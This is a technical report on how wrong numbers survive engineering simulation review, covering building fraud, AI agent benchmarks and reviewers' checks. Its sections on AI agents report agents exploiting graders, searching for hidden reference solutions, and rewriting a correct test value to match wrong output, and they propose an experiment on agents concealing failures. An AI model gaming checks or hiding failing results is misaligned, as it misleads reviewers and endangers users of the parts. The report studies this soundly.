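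By most accounts, the discovery began when another designer noticed how little reinforcement one of the buildings had and told eHomes, an inspection company that had passed some of Aneha's work. eHomes then reported it to the ministry. A court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison in 2006.

The error was in the load, not the mesh, and a reviewer could have checked the load with one multiplication. For an ordinary mid-rise building in a moderate earthquake, the Japanese rules set the horizontal force at ground level at about a fifth of the building's weight. Ten concrete floors of 300 m², at a typical 13 kN per square metre, weigh 39,000 kN, so the calculation should start from a force of about 7,800 kN. If it starts from 4,000 kN, the reviewer needs an explanation before looking at the stresses.

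The old system was weak partly because inspectors mostly checked whether the documents were complete and consistent, and a careful falsifier can pass that check. Japan's parliament changed the law in 2006. From June 2007, larger buildings needed a second review, in which structural specialists examine the calculation itself and can rerun some calculations from the submitted data. Japan also created a separate qualification for senior structural designers. The reform slowed approvals, and housing starts fell sharply in the second half of 2007.

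### Errors that never meet their load

These cases show that designers, reviewers and inspectors can all miss a wrong number. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators study structures that fail, and most understated results do not lead to failure.

A safety factor hides them. Let S be the safety factor, u the fraction by which the reported stress is too low, and f the largest load that the part ever meets, as a share of its design load. A part that only just passed its check breaks under a single load if

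f/(1 − u) > S

With a safety factor of 1.5, the understatement has to be larger than these values:

| Largest load the part meets | Understatement needed for failure |
|---|---|
| 100% of design load | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |

Coarse meshes commonly underestimate peak stress by 20%. An error of that size would therefore not break such a part even at its full design load, but it would use up more than half of the margin meant for bad material and unexpected loads. The same error greatly shortens a part's fatigue life, but the crack may appear only years later. By then the original mesh may be lost, or nobody may connect it with the failure.

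Sleipner and the Florida bridge both had to carry loads that were certain to occur. The Sleipner wall was exposed to 93% of its greatest planned water pressure before the platform entered service, and the bridge had to hold up its own weight. Aneha's buildings had to withstand an earthquake that might not come for decades. If the other designer had not spoken up, many of them would probably have stood for years and appeared sound.

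Case reports also lack a comparison group. Sleipner A was the twelfth platform of its type from the same builder. The survival of the first eleven does not show that their meshes were better, because their walls may have had more steel or more margin for other reasons. After a collapse, investigators search the design until they find what was wrong, and an equally thorough search of a sound structure would probably find some errors too. Several errors coincided at Sleipner and in Florida, but this does not mean that errors usually come in groups. The safety factor more often absorbs a single error, so one would expect to see several together among failures.

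Recalculating a random sample, as suggested for comparing offices, would give a better estimate if the sample included parts that have performed well. Japan's checks of Aneha's other buildings came closer to this than most failure investigations do, because they included buildings that were still standing. But the ministry chose those buildings because Aneha had worked on them, so the results cannot show how common such falsification was among other designers.

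## Experiments with AI agents and automated optimisers

Researchers can give AI agents the same task many times, knowing the right answer in advance, then count the wrong results and look for what they have in common. A failure investigation, by contrast, starts with one bad outcome. So far, experiments with agents have produced much more evidence about the agents' mistakes than about their motives.

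### Engineering agents in late 2026

Cole and colleagues ran 14 AI models on the 26 long tasks of OWE-Bench, eight times each. In one task, the agent improves a procedure for sizing concrete buildings. The graders apply the procedure to ten buildings of 6 to 20 storeys that the agent has not seen, and reward low cost only if a design passes the structural checks. In another task, the agent has up to eight hours to design an electric aircraft. It can measure parts, write its own physics models and fly a few practice flights, but it cannot run the simulator used for the 34 hidden flights.

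A score of 0% represents the starting solution, and 100% represents an estimate of the best result current technology allows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. Only one of 112 attempts at the aircraft task reached 100%. The scores are weak evidence of how agents perform on routine work, because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent already got two-thirds of the way to 100%.

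On 21 of the tasks, the same solution could be scored both on the cases provided to the agent and on hidden ones. The hidden scores were 18 points lower on average. The gap was between 10 and 22 points for most models, and 35 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents also overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, roughly what one would expect if they had assumed they would do as well on the hidden cases as on the provided ones.

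This gap can arise without dishonesty. An agent that keeps whichever version scores best on the provided cases selects partly for luck, which is the optimizer's curse again, and some hidden cases deliberately differ from the provided ones. A reviewer who sees only the load cases the agent worked on will therefore probably overrate the design. One extra load case that the agent did not have is a fairer test.

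*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests a more basic skill, operating scientific programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Its 146 tasks include some in OpenFOAM and Ansys, and the graders inspect the files and program state the agent leaves behind. The strongest agent's success rate was about 70% on average and about 40% on the hardest tasks. A reviewer can therefore expect submissions that an agent prepared from start to finish, some with mistakes it did not notice.

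### A model as judge of finished runs

Letting an agent that runs a simulation also decide whether the result is good enough would save effort. Oza and colleagues tested this with CFD Forge by replaying 36 recorded states of flow simulations. Sixteen were genuine records. Another 18 were copies of a sound run in which the researchers had altered one diagnostic, for instance by marking the solver as unfinished or making a minimum value negative. The last two reproduced old faults in the checking software.

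The researchers compared four ways of deciding whether to accept a state. They tested most states several times, and the table shows the number of decisions to accept a state that fails the checks.

| Who decides | Planted faults accepted | Genuine records wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no AI model | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Fixed checks, after a proposal from the model | 0 of 53 | 0 of 79 |
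| Model that sees the check results | 0 of 53 | 0 of 79 |
| Model that sees only the measurements | 50 of 53 | 7 of 79 |

The model working alone could not have detected five of the 18 faults, because they changed information it never received. It accepted 12 of the other 13 in all three repeats, usually on the grounds that the run had reached its target time, even when the record showed that the solver had not finished.

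The result is striking, but the experiment is a weak test of AI judgement in general. It used gemini-3.5-flash-lite, a small, fast model, and a stronger one may do better. The instructions also differed between the setups, so the missing check results may not explain the whole difference. The fixed checks scored perfectly partly because Oza and colleagues used those checks' own verdicts as the right answers for the genuine records. The faults were edited diagnostics, and the model was never given a run with a coarse mesh and asked whether the peak value was reliable.

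The two old software faults show the opposite risk, that a faulty check can reject a sound run. In one, the checking program misread a routine start-up message as a fatal error, and all four setups rejected a healthy run. In the other, a faulty mass balance made the fixed checks stop a run that only needed more time, while the model without the check results gave the correct verdict, which was to continue. Fixed checks protect against a model's bad judgement, but they also need to be tested.

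In one of the live sessions, the agent was asked whether the result for a supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. It refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells. Both runs were healthy, so the model proposed to accept the result, but the program refused because nobody had set a limit on how much the two answers could differ. The agent had done the right calculation, but two healthy runs cannot by themselves show that the result is independent of the mesh.

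Pictures of the flow give a model more to judge by. Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *AI CFD Scientist*, describe a research system in which a model that can read images inspects plots of each finished flow before the system uses it. They took four sound cases and planted four kinds of failure in each:

| Planted failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| Requested output missing | 4 of 4 |
| Value of the wrong size | 4 of 4 |
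| Output full of zeros or invalid numbers | 4 of 4 |
| Run stopped before the flow settled | 2 of 4 |

The two misses matter most for a reviewer. The researchers had shortened the runs and changed the stop time in the settings file to match, so each run lasted as long as the file specified. A picture taken at the end doesn't show whether the flow was still changing, and the turbulent cube could have passed a visual check in the same way. A reviewer can find evidence of the early stop in the history of the quantity of interest, or by comparing the stop time with the time the fluid needs to cross the domain.

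Four runs per failure are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, and the study's four clean runs are too few to show how often the model raises false alarms. Even if it raised none in those four runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in two.

The same system did better on a backward-facing step, where it detected an error in how its own software measured the reattachment point and declined to rank four turbulence models. Two general-purpose research agents, running on the same model, GPT-5.5, published rankings without a mesh study or measured data. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Somasekharan and colleagues graded the work by hand and one of the three systems was their own. Their system also includes a mesh-independence gate, which the other two lack.

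### Checks that repeat the mistake

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined what goes wrong with the tests that agents write for their own simulation code. They gave six models 17 finite element tasks, such as plate bending, yielding metals and vibrating solids. The models worked in two agent frameworks, with five attempts per task, and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of the 926 completed submissions, 249 (27%) failed an independent comparison with reference code.

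The researchers then looked at how the agents had checked those 249 before submitting them. One submission can appear in several rows.

| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73%) | Tests on a perfect cube only, then failure on a distorted mesh |
| General properties only | 175 (70%) | A symmetric stiffness matrix taken as proof of a correct solver |
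| Expected answer with the same error as the code | 71 (29%) | One misreading of a material parameter, in both code and test |
| Test, or its interpretation, changed to fit the code | 30 (12%) | A correct expected stress replaced by one that matched the wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6%) | An untested revision with negative accumulated plastic strain |
| Tolerance too loose | 11 (4%) | A zero displacement would have passed |

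The 71 shared errors are the most deceptive for an outside reader, because the evidence looks like a hand calculation that agrees with the program. In a made-up example, a brief gives the slope of stress against plastic strain as 50 GPa for a metal with an elastic modulus of 200 GPa. The slope against total strain is then 200 × 50/(200 + 50), or 40 GPa. An agent that mistakes 50 GPa for the slope against total strain will make the stress rise 25% too steeply after yield. If it also calculates the expected stress from that misreading, the program's result will match the test's expected value exactly.

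A reviewer should therefore ask where the expected value came from. If the reviewer supplies the inputs, an exact solution such as Kirsch's, or the balance between load and support forces, does not depend on how the agent interpreted the brief.

Having one model write the code and another test it seems to reduce errors. In a study by Hamdi and colleagues, the testing model could run the program but not read its source, and it wrote its tests from the task description. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, 6 of 85 submissions (7%) were wrong. With the roles reversed, 10 of 85 (12%) were wrong. When each model worked alone and had to answer in one attempt without running any code, about 18% of Astra's answers and 13% of Fable's were wrong. The study did not test either model alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may come from that ability rather than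 from separating the two jobs.

In one exchange, a second tester found an error that the first test had missed. Fable's first program for a rubber-like solid matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about eleven decimal places. Astra then moved every point on the boundary sideways by the same amount. Every interior point should have moved with the boundary, but one did not. Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative in the element formulas.

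The counts in the table are less reliable than they appear, because AI judges assigned the categories. The three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 submissions, and a fourth model decided the rest. The percentages also cover only failed submissions, so they do not measure how often agents used equally weak tests and succeeded by luck.

### A wrong result with a fluent defence

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon, growing on copper in a hot gas. The paper calls a simulation a false summit if it converges and looks plausible but is based on wrong physics.

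In the clearest case, Claude had written the formula for gas density upside down. The graphene covered 98.5% of its surface in half a second, about 200 times too fast. There were none of the usual warning signs: the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance closed almost to rounding error. When questioned about the speed, Claude defended it by citing the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies the gas. Questioned again, Claude gave a more detailed version of the same argument, and the third time it gave a different argument for the same conclusion. The researchers found the fault by checking the code term by term.

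The theory that Claude cited is sound, and so is the theory of singularities that an analyst may cite to dismiss a high peak at a screw hole. But either theory may not apply to the case at hand, and a better-written explanation does not settle whether it does. A reviewer does better to ask for a calculation that could contradict the explanation, such as a third mesh at the screw hole or an estimate of the coverage time from published reaction rates.

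GPT's worst error in the study was less dramatic. It entered an inlet speed of 14.6 m/s, and the value survived 13 further prompts before anyone noticed. The check at that stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, which says nothing about whether the inlet speed is right. The correct value takes a few lines:

- gas supplied: 100.5 cm³ per minute, measured at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C
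- at 0.8 torr and 300 K: 100.5 × (760/0.8) × (300/273) = about 105,000 cm³ per minute
- cross-section of a 2.54 cm tube: 5.07 cm²
- speed: 105,000/(60 × 5.07) = 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s

This case involves one inexperienced user and one difficult problem, and the models (GPT-5.4 and 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.6) were no longer the newest by late 2026. It shows that an agent can argue for a wrong result, but not how often this happens. When the researcher added rules drawn from the literature to the instructions, the number of prompts needed for the last stage fell from 23 to 2 with GPT and from 11 to 4 with Claude, but the upside-down density formula still appeared in one of these runs.

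### Checkerboards in early topology optimisation

Unlike the agents described so far, which had no particular reason to err in one direction, an automated optimiser does have one, because it keeps whichever design has the best computed score. If a numerical error improves the score of some designs, the search moves towards them, even though nobody intended it.

The classic example comes from topology optimisation, which decides where to put material in a part. The program divides the available space into elements and looks for the stiffest arrangement of solid and empty ones for a given weight. When the method spread in the late 1980s and early 1990s, many of its designs contained patches where solid and empty elements alternated in a checkerboard pattern. By the mid-1990s, researchers had shown that the pattern was an artefact of the elements, though some had at first taken it for a real,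 very efficient microstructure.

Squares of metal that touch only at their corners can carry almost no load. A mesh with one four-node element per square hides this weakness, because two elements that share a corner node count as firmly connected there. If a checkerboard of solid and empty squares stretches evenly, the two solid squares at each node pull on it with equal and opposite forces. The forces balance, so the even stretch solves the model's equations, and each solid square stores as much energy as it would in a full sheet. Half of the squares are solid, so the checkerboard appears half as stiff as solid metal in every direction.

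No real material can match this. For a sheet with holes that is equally stiff in every direction, theory limits the elastic modulus to

E f/(3 − 2f)

where E is the modulus of the solid metal and f the fraction of the area that is solid. The comparison for f = 0.5 is:

| Half the material, arranged as | Modulus |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, as computed with one element per square | E/2 |
| Best possible sheet with holes, equally stiff in every direction | E/4 |
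| Uniform half-density material, as the optimiser counts it | E/8 |
| Checkerboard in reality | Almost zero |

In the third row, the program multiplies E by the cube of the density, a common way to discourage designs made of half-dense material, which nobody can manufacture. The checkerboard's false stiffness is then four times the stiffness of the same material spread evenly.

The error leaves a visible pattern in a plot of the design, and a finer mesh exposes it. If the analyst splits each square into smaller elements without changing the design, the corner joints start to give way and the stiffness falls with each refinement. Modern programs usually prevent the pattern by averaging over a distance larger than one element as they search for a design. A reviewer who receives an optimised part can still ask whether the reported stiffness comes from the optimiser's mesh or a new one. The result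 from Upadhyay and Reinhart's hole optimiser, which picked the smallest hole it could, probably depended on its mesh in much the same way.

Automated search can also exploit arithmetic errors in a simulation. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt used an evolutionary method to develop software for braking aircraft with a cable as they land. Some of the programs scored almost perfectly by applying a force so large that it would have killed a real pilot. The computer could not store the number and recorded zero instead, so the simulation showed no stress on the aircraft.

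### Wings that a fast model overrates

Design searches often replace most simulations with a surrogate, a model trained on earlier results that predicts new ones almost instantly. The surrogate adds a numerical weakness that the search can exploit. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on wings for high-speed flight. Each wing has 38 design variables and is scored by its lift-to-drag ratio, averaged over three speeds. The surrogate predicts the score in about a second, while a CFD evaluation takes around 30 hours of processor time on average.

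Of 6,629 requests for a CFD evaluation, 4,009 produced no score. In 2,730 of these, the program could not make a usable mesh, and most of the others failed in the flow solver. By contrast, 999 of 1,000 ordinary wings from the surrogate's own data set meshed without a problem. The researchers chose wings that had worked before, which favours them in the comparison, but the difference is too large for that to explain it fully. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that converged, so it had no examples of shapes that fail, and it often predicted strong scores for them.

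Two versions of the same search method show how this affects the result. One relied on the surrogate to propose wings, then tested the best 32. The other used each CFD result to change what it proposed next.

| | Surrogate proposes, CFD tests | CFD results change the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| CFD tests with a score, low lift | 0% | 4% |
| CFD tests with a score, medium lift | 26% | 77% |
| CFD tests with a score, high lift | 37% | 77% |
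| Searches that ended with a valid wing, medium lift | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average score of those wings | about 33.2 | 33.0 |

The average in the last row leaves out failed searches, so someone who saw only that row would choose the left-hand method, even though six of its ten searches at medium lift produced nothing usable. A reviewer should ask how many simulations failed during the search that produced the reported design, and whether the design's score comes from CFD or from the surrogate.

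Yang and colleagues point out that a failed evaluation does not prove that a wing is bad, since another meshing method might work. Either way, a reviewer has no result to check, because the simulation was not completed.

AI agents handled this problem fairly well when they could see the CFD results. In one search, the agent noticed that the predictions were too optimistic and added a penalty for wings far from the known ones. The CFD score then rose from 33.15 to 33.40. In 28 of 30 longer searches, the agent's last recommendation was a wing with a valid CFD score. These results don't allow a fair ranking of the agents against the other methods, because the agents and the other methods started with different information and used different amounts of computing.

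An automated search can also overfit to a single test case. Somasekharan and colleagues used their system to search for a correction to the Spalart-Allmaras turbulence model that would better match known wall friction on a row of identical hills. After 44 rounds, the error had fallen by 7.9%. The best formula adds and removes turbulence at fixed positions along the hill, so there is little reason to expect it to improve predictions for other shapes. The researchers state that they have not tested it on any.

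### Error, exploitation and concealment

All of these cases can give a reviewer a wrong number, but for different reasons. In this report, an error is a mistake or an unexamined default. Exploitation occurs when a search keeps whatever scores best and so drifts to where the score no longer measures real quality. Concealment occurs when an analyst or agent has evidence that the part fails and arranges the submission so that the reviewer will not learn of it.

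| | What a complete log would contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No result that contradicts the submission, or one that the agent misunderstood | GPT's inlet speed |
| Exploitation | A series of designs or runs whose choice follows the score | Checkerboards |
| Concealment | A failing result that the agent understood, then a submission without it | Aneha's altered earthquake forces |

The checkerboards show why a suspicious pattern is not enough to establish intent. Optimisers of the early 1990s had no representation of what stiffness was for, yet they repeatedly found the weak point of the four-node element. A favourable number that depends on a numerical flaw is therefore good evidence of a search, but little evidence of what the searcher knew.

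AI agents are harder to classify, because they can read the brief and may understand what the score is meant to measure. Cole and colleagues audited every run for cheating and set the score to zero if a deliberate exploit had reached the graded work. This changed the scores of 8 of 2,912 runs (0.3%). More runs contained such exploits, but the others had already scored zero. The organisers had first told agents to look for loopholes, so the rate might have been higher on less carefully built tasks. In early runs of the finite element coding study, some agents searched for the reference solutions outside their working folder, and Hamdi and colleagues then sealed the folder off. In both cases agents tried to exploit the grading, but neither case involves an agent presenting an unsafe part as safe.

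The 30 submissions in which an agent changed a test, or its reading of one, come closer to concealment. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output. If the model had already identified the error in its code, this was concealment. But a programmer who trusts the code will also change a test that the code fails, which is an ordinary error. The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish the two, although the graphene case shows that the reasoning behind a plain mistake can be persuasive.

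Whether the cause was error, exploitation or concealment hardly affects the decision to accept or reject the part, but it does affect what to do next. Training or a better default can fix an error. Exploitation calls for a check outside the score the search optimises, such as analysing an optimised part on a new mesh. After concealment, the reviewer can no longer rely on anything the submitter could have left out, and needs a log the submitter cannot edit.

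### How to test for hidden failures

None of the experiments described here gave an agent a failing part, control of the mesh and a reason to want the part to pass, so they do not show whether an agent would choose numerical settings to hide a structural failure. The statistical experiments with agents suggest that the wording of the request would affect whether it did, though an agent may be less likely to do so if it knows that a reviewer can refine the mesh.

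A direct test could use parts like the plate with a hole, where a coarse mesh gives 188 MPa and a fine one gives 300 MPa. Because any capable model can supply the textbook factor of three, the parts should have less familiar shapes, and the researchers should calculate a reference stress for each in advance. Each agent would receive the drawing, the load, the allowable stress and a solver, and would choose the elements, the mesh and the stress recovery method. It would also have ample computing time for a fine mesh, so a lack of time could not explain the choice of a coarse one.

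The researchers would then assign the trials at random to four groups:

| Request | Allowable stress | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Report whether the part passes | 250 MPa, so the part fails | Ordinary carelessness |
| The customer needs the part to pass | 250 MPa, so the part fails | The effect of pressure |
| The customer needs the part to pass | 350 MPa, so the part passes on any mesh | Mesh choice when nothing depends on it |
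| The customer hopes to justify a thicker part | 250 MPa, so the part fails | Pressure in the opposite direction |

A careless agent would use about the same mesh in all four groups. If the mesh at the hole is coarser only in the second group, the desired verdict is probably influencing the agent's choice. That alone would not show concealment, because the agent may never have seen the higher stress. So in half of the trials, the supplied starting mesh should be fine enough to show the failure on the first run. The main outcome would be how often an agent obtains a reliable stress above the limit and then submits a lower one without mentioning it. The experimenters would have to keep a record of every run, including those the agent deletes, where the agent cannot reach it.

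The experiment would need only a modest number of trials. If 5% of agents hid the failure after the neutral request and 20% did so under pressure, about 75 trials in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If no agent hid it in 100 trials, the true rate for that model and request would very likely be below 3%. A different model would need separate trials, as would a longer project in which the agent has already told the customer that the part will pass. Agents might behave better if they recognise a test, so the files should look like ordinary work.

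The researchers could then reuse the submissions to test reviewers' checks. They could mix them with honest submissions, give them to reviewers without the logs, and record which failures each check finds and how long it takes.

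## Checks that need only the submitted files

The quickest checks use only the files that the solver read and wrote, and need no new simulation. A reviewer can test little from a report that contains only a colour plot and a maximum stress. With the files listed in the table, most checks take a few minutes each.

| File | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Input file | Element types, loads, supports, wall treatment, roughness, stopping rule |
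| Mesh | Element sizes at fillets and walls, distance to the outer boundaries |
| Raw solver output, with stresses before averaging | Stress jumps, place of the highest stress, y+ |
| Full history of forces, losses and residuals | Whether the run had settled |
| Solver log | Software version, warnings, whether the run finished |
| List of all runs, including abandoned ones | Whether the analyst reported the most favourable one |

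The software version matters because most input files leave many settings blank. The program fills these with defaults, which can change between releases, so a later version may run the same file with a different element formulation or stress recovery.

### What the standards require

NASA's current standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), is among the more detailed. It applies to decisions that may significantly affect human safety or mission success. Teams must record the inputs and their sources, the reasons for the setup, and every warning or error message with an explanation. NASA only recommends that they record the software's revision number and estimates of discretization and iterative error. Teams must tell decision makers how uncertain the result is, but they can meet this requirement by clearly stating that no estimate exists. NASA sets no minimum level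 of credibility, so a reviewer can't treat compliance as proof that the mesh was fine enough.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the best-known general standards. Its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), reaffirmed in 2025, provides a common language and general guidance. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), reaffirmed in 2021, describes how to estimate accuracy by comparing a calculation with a measurement of the same quantity. For medical devices, a third standard, VVUQ 40, calls for more evidence when a decision relies heavily on the model or when a wrong decision would do more harm. ASME (2026) presents it as a framework for submissions to the FDA. The FDA's November 2023 guidance on the credibility of such simulations gives manufacturers nonbinding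 recommendations. Its 2016 guidance on reporting calls for a description of the mesh and the solver settings.

Europe's new code for steel structures designed with finite elements, EN 1993-1-14, appeared on 8 October 2025, according to LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory. For construction in the UK, however, British designers should keep using the first generation of Eurocodes, according to BSI's *Eurocode 3* (2025). *Structural steel design assisted by finite element analysis*, by the code's drafters Dunai, Kövesdi and colleagues, lists the errors that verification should look for, including an unsuitable mesh size, element type, load step or solver setting. But a designer who has already verified a similar model for a standard type of failure need not repeat the verification. A submission can therefore follow the code without containing a mesh convergence study, in which case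 the reviewer should ask to see the earlier one. In the draft code, CEN's *Eurocode 3* (2023), the clause on documentation filled less than a page.

The code also contains a threshold that a reviewer can apply with a calculator. If finite elements and traditional formulas give utilisation ratios (load effect divided by resistance) that differ by more than 15 to 20%, the designer should prove that the model is appropriate. With a limit of 250 MPa, the plate with a hole has a ratio of 0.75 on the coarse mesh and 1.2 by hand calculation, a 37% difference that would require the designer to justify the model. Poor stress recovery, which can lower the result by 10 to 15%, would not trigger this requirement.

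### Structural checks

The times below are rough estimates for a reviewer who knows the software and can open the files.

| Check | Minutes | Fault it finds | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element types | 1–2 | Linear tetrahedra in bending, line elements at a hole | Distorted elements of a good type |
| Element size against fillet radius | 5–10 | Too few elements on the curve, or no fillet at all | Peak stress lost in recovery |
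| Stress jumps before averaging | 5 | A gradient too steep for the mesh | Neighbouring elements with the same error |
| Hourglass energy | 2 | Zigzag movement held back by artificial stiffness | A small affected region in a large model |
| Location of the highest stress | 2–5 | A peak left out of the report, or a singularity | A peak that the mesh has flattened |

The element type is a short code in the input file. In Abaqus, for example, C3D4 is the four-node tetrahedron that performed worst in the bending tests, and C3D10 is its quadratic version. An R at the end means reduced integration. A reviewer can find the code with a text search, then check the mesh for badly skewed elements where the part bends.

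To check the element size, the reviewer needs the smallest fillet radius on the drawing. The arc of a 90-degree fillet is 1.57 times its radius, or about 8 mm for the bracket's 5 mm fillet. Stress drops roughly as steeply at a fillet as at a hole of the same radius, so the hole is a fair guide. With one stress value per element, it took 16 elements around a quarter of the hole to reduce the error to 10%. Fitting 16 elements along the fillet's arc makes each about 0.5 mm long. Quadratic elements can be several times larger.

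Stress jumps show how much the stress changes from one element to the next, and they also give a rough minimum for the missing peak. In the plate with a hole, let each element report the exact stress at its centre. The edge of the hole is half an element away from the first centre, and the stress rises more steeply towards the edge, so the reported peak must be too low by more than half the jump between the first two elements:

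| Element length | Jump between first two elements | Half the jump | Actual shortfall at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2a | 0.62S | 0.31S | 0.56S |
| 0.1a | 0.45S | 0.23S | 0.31S |
| 0.05a | 0.28S | 0.14S | 0.17S |

Here a is the radius of the hole and S is the stress far from it. Adding half the jump to the reported stress gives the same result as extending a straight line through the first two values to the edge.

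Checking for stress jumps between elements works only on unaveraged stresses, because averaging removes the jumps. It also fails if neighbouring elements share the same error. For example, a beam under uniform bending may be modelled with the stiff four-node elements that produce false shear, each four times as long as it is deep. Every element then has the same bending stress, so a plot of it along the beam is smooth, but at 15% of the true value. The error is visible in the shear stress, which should be zero but rises in each element to about 1.4 times the computed bending stress, then changes sign at the next boundary. A program that samples stress only at the element centres hides this shear error too.

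ESRD warns that a smooth plot isn't enough even on a good mesh. As an example, it analyzed a round bar with a semicircular groove seven times on the same 3,665 elements, raising the polynomial order each time. The mesh in the groove was fairly fine, but the peak stress changed considerably over the first three runs before it settled at 4.27 MPa. ESRD sells software that raises the order automatically, so the example suits its product, but the warning applies to any program.

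In the same example, formulas from three engineering handbooks gave peaks between 4.12 and 4.44 MPa, which is from 3% too low to 4% too high. A reviewer can therefore use a handbook value to catch a peak that is 20% too low, but not one that is 3% too low.

Many programs also print an estimate of the error over the whole model. It is a poor guide to the peak stress because the region around the peak is so small. Suppose the stress there is three times the stress elsewhere, the region fills one ten-thousandth of the part, and the computed stress in it is 20% too low. The usual measure, based on strain energy, gives

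global error ≈ √((0.2 × 3)² × 1/10,000) = 0.6%

An analyst could report this figure honestly, and a reader would probably find it reassuring. In ESRD's last run the estimate was 0.01%, so a 20% error could exist only in an extremely small region. But few routine models have an estimate that low.

A model-wide figure for hourglass energy can also hide a local problem. Analysts often accept artificial energy of up to about 5% of the total strain energy. If the material around a notch holds 2% of the strain energy and half of that is artificial, the notch adds only 1% to the model-wide figure. The reviewer should ask for the artificial share of the strain energy in the region of interest.

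To check the location of the highest stress, the reviewer sorts the raw output for the whole model and compares the top value with the reported one. If they differ, the analyst has left something out, sometimes for a good reason. According to Dunai and colleagues, a designer may neglect stress concentrations when using computed stresses in the code's strength formulas, but not when checking fatigue or fracture. Sorting can't find a peak that the mesh did not produce, as at the ends of Sleipner's tricell walls, so it also helps to mark the holes, fillets, welds and changes of section on the drawing before looking at any plot, then read the stress at each one.

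### Flow checks

| Check | Minutes | Fault it finds | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| y+ map | 5 | A mesh that does not suit the wall treatment | An unsuitable turbulence model |
| Domain dimensions | 2–5 | Boundaries too close to the body | Unsuitable conditions on a distant boundary |
| Histories of forces and losses | 5–10 | A run that stopped early, a short averaging window | Oscillations that the setup suppresses |
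| Mass, momentum and energy balances | 5–15 | An unfinished run, a wrong flow rate | Mostly, a coarse mesh |

A single average y+ is little use. If y+ is 1 on half of the wall and 59 on the other half, the average is 30, although y+ is not near 30 anywhere. The reviewer should look at a map of y+ for each operating condition and compare it with the wall treatment in the input file.

The map can also be wrong, because the program calculates y+ from its own wall friction. In the 0.1 m pipe with no wall function and the first point 1.05 mm from the wall, the program predicted only 29% of the friction. Since y+ varies with the square root of friction, the map would show about 27 instead of 50. The reviewer can avoid this error by calculating y+ with the friction from a handbook formula and the distance from the mesh. A good map also doesn't rule out an unsuitable turbulence model, as the k-ε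 results for the diffuser showed.

The smallest and largest coordinates in the mesh give the dimensions of the domain. The reviewer can use these to calculate the blockage ratio and the distances in body lengths, then compare them with the guidelines for that kind of flow. For an airfoil, the reviewer can also estimate the error with the formula that Golmirzaee and Wood fitted to their results. With a lift coefficient of 1 and a boundary 20 chords away, the extra drag is 0.0205/20, or about 10 counts. The formula applies to boundary conditions like theirs, so the reviewer also has to check the boundary conditions in the input file.

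Force histories should cover the whole run and include every component. In the cube simulation, the drag had settled while the side force was still doubling. A quick first test is to compare the length of the run with the time the fluid takes to cross the domain. At 1 m/s, fluid takes 2 seconds to cross a 2 m domain, so a 1.5-second run ends before the fluid that entered at the start reaches the outlet. A symmetry plane or a steady solver can prevent an oscillation, which then won't appear in the history. For a cylinder or a tall building, the reviewer should check the input file for both, even if the curves are flat.

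### Balances that hold on any mesh

Some of the most popular checks pass on almost any mesh. One is that the support forces in a stress calculation add up to the applied load, which analysts often present as evidence that the model is sound. They add up whatever the element size, because shifting an element sideways without deforming it creates no stress in it. The forces at the corners of each element therefore always add up to zero, and the supports have to carry the whole load. In the plate with a hole, the forces balance whether the calculated peak stress is 188 MPa or 300 MPa.

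Checking that the support forces balance the load can reveal a load in the wrong units, a load on the wrong area or a solver that stopped too soon, but only if the reviewer takes the load from the design brief. Using the load in the input file would not have exposed Aneha's calculations, because the support forces in a computer model balance a reduced earthquake force as exactly as the correct one.

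Adding up the stresses across a section can mislead in the same way, although it seems a stricter check. In the plate with elements 0.2a wide, multiplying the stress at the centre of the first element by the element's width gives a force of 0.488Sa per unit thickness. The exact force over that width is 0.494Sa, so the calculated force is only 1% too low, even though the stress at the edge of the hole is 19% too low.

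Flow solvers conserve mass in a similar way. Most treat whatever leaves one cell as entering the next, so gains and losses inside the domain cancel at any cell size. If inflow and outflow differ, the iterations have not finished or a boundary condition is wrong, but the drag can be wrong even when they agree.

Neelan and Seshaditya (2026) concede this about their own scoring in *AutoFOAM*, an AI agent that turns a sentence into an OpenFOAM case, runs it, scores it from 0 to 1 and later trains on its best runs. Convergence and residuals account for 0.80 of the score, and the rest comes from choosing a suitable solver, including an inlet and outlet, and conserving mass. A run must score above 0.65 to enter the training data, and full convergence with low residuals is already worth 0.70 before any penalties.

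The researchers acknowledge that a converged run can pass with an entirely incorrect drag coefficient, for example because the reference velocity is wrong. The drag coefficient is the drag force divided by ½ρU²A, where ρ is the density, U the reference velocity and A a reference area, so a value of U that is 10% too high makes the coefficient 17% too low without changing the flow. Numerical faults can also pass, because the score doesn't depend on y+, the size of the domain or a second mesh. In a test with 110 new requests, every case ran without a fatal error. This is good evidence that AutoFOAM writes valid input files for the shapes it supports, but it doesn't show that the forces are right.

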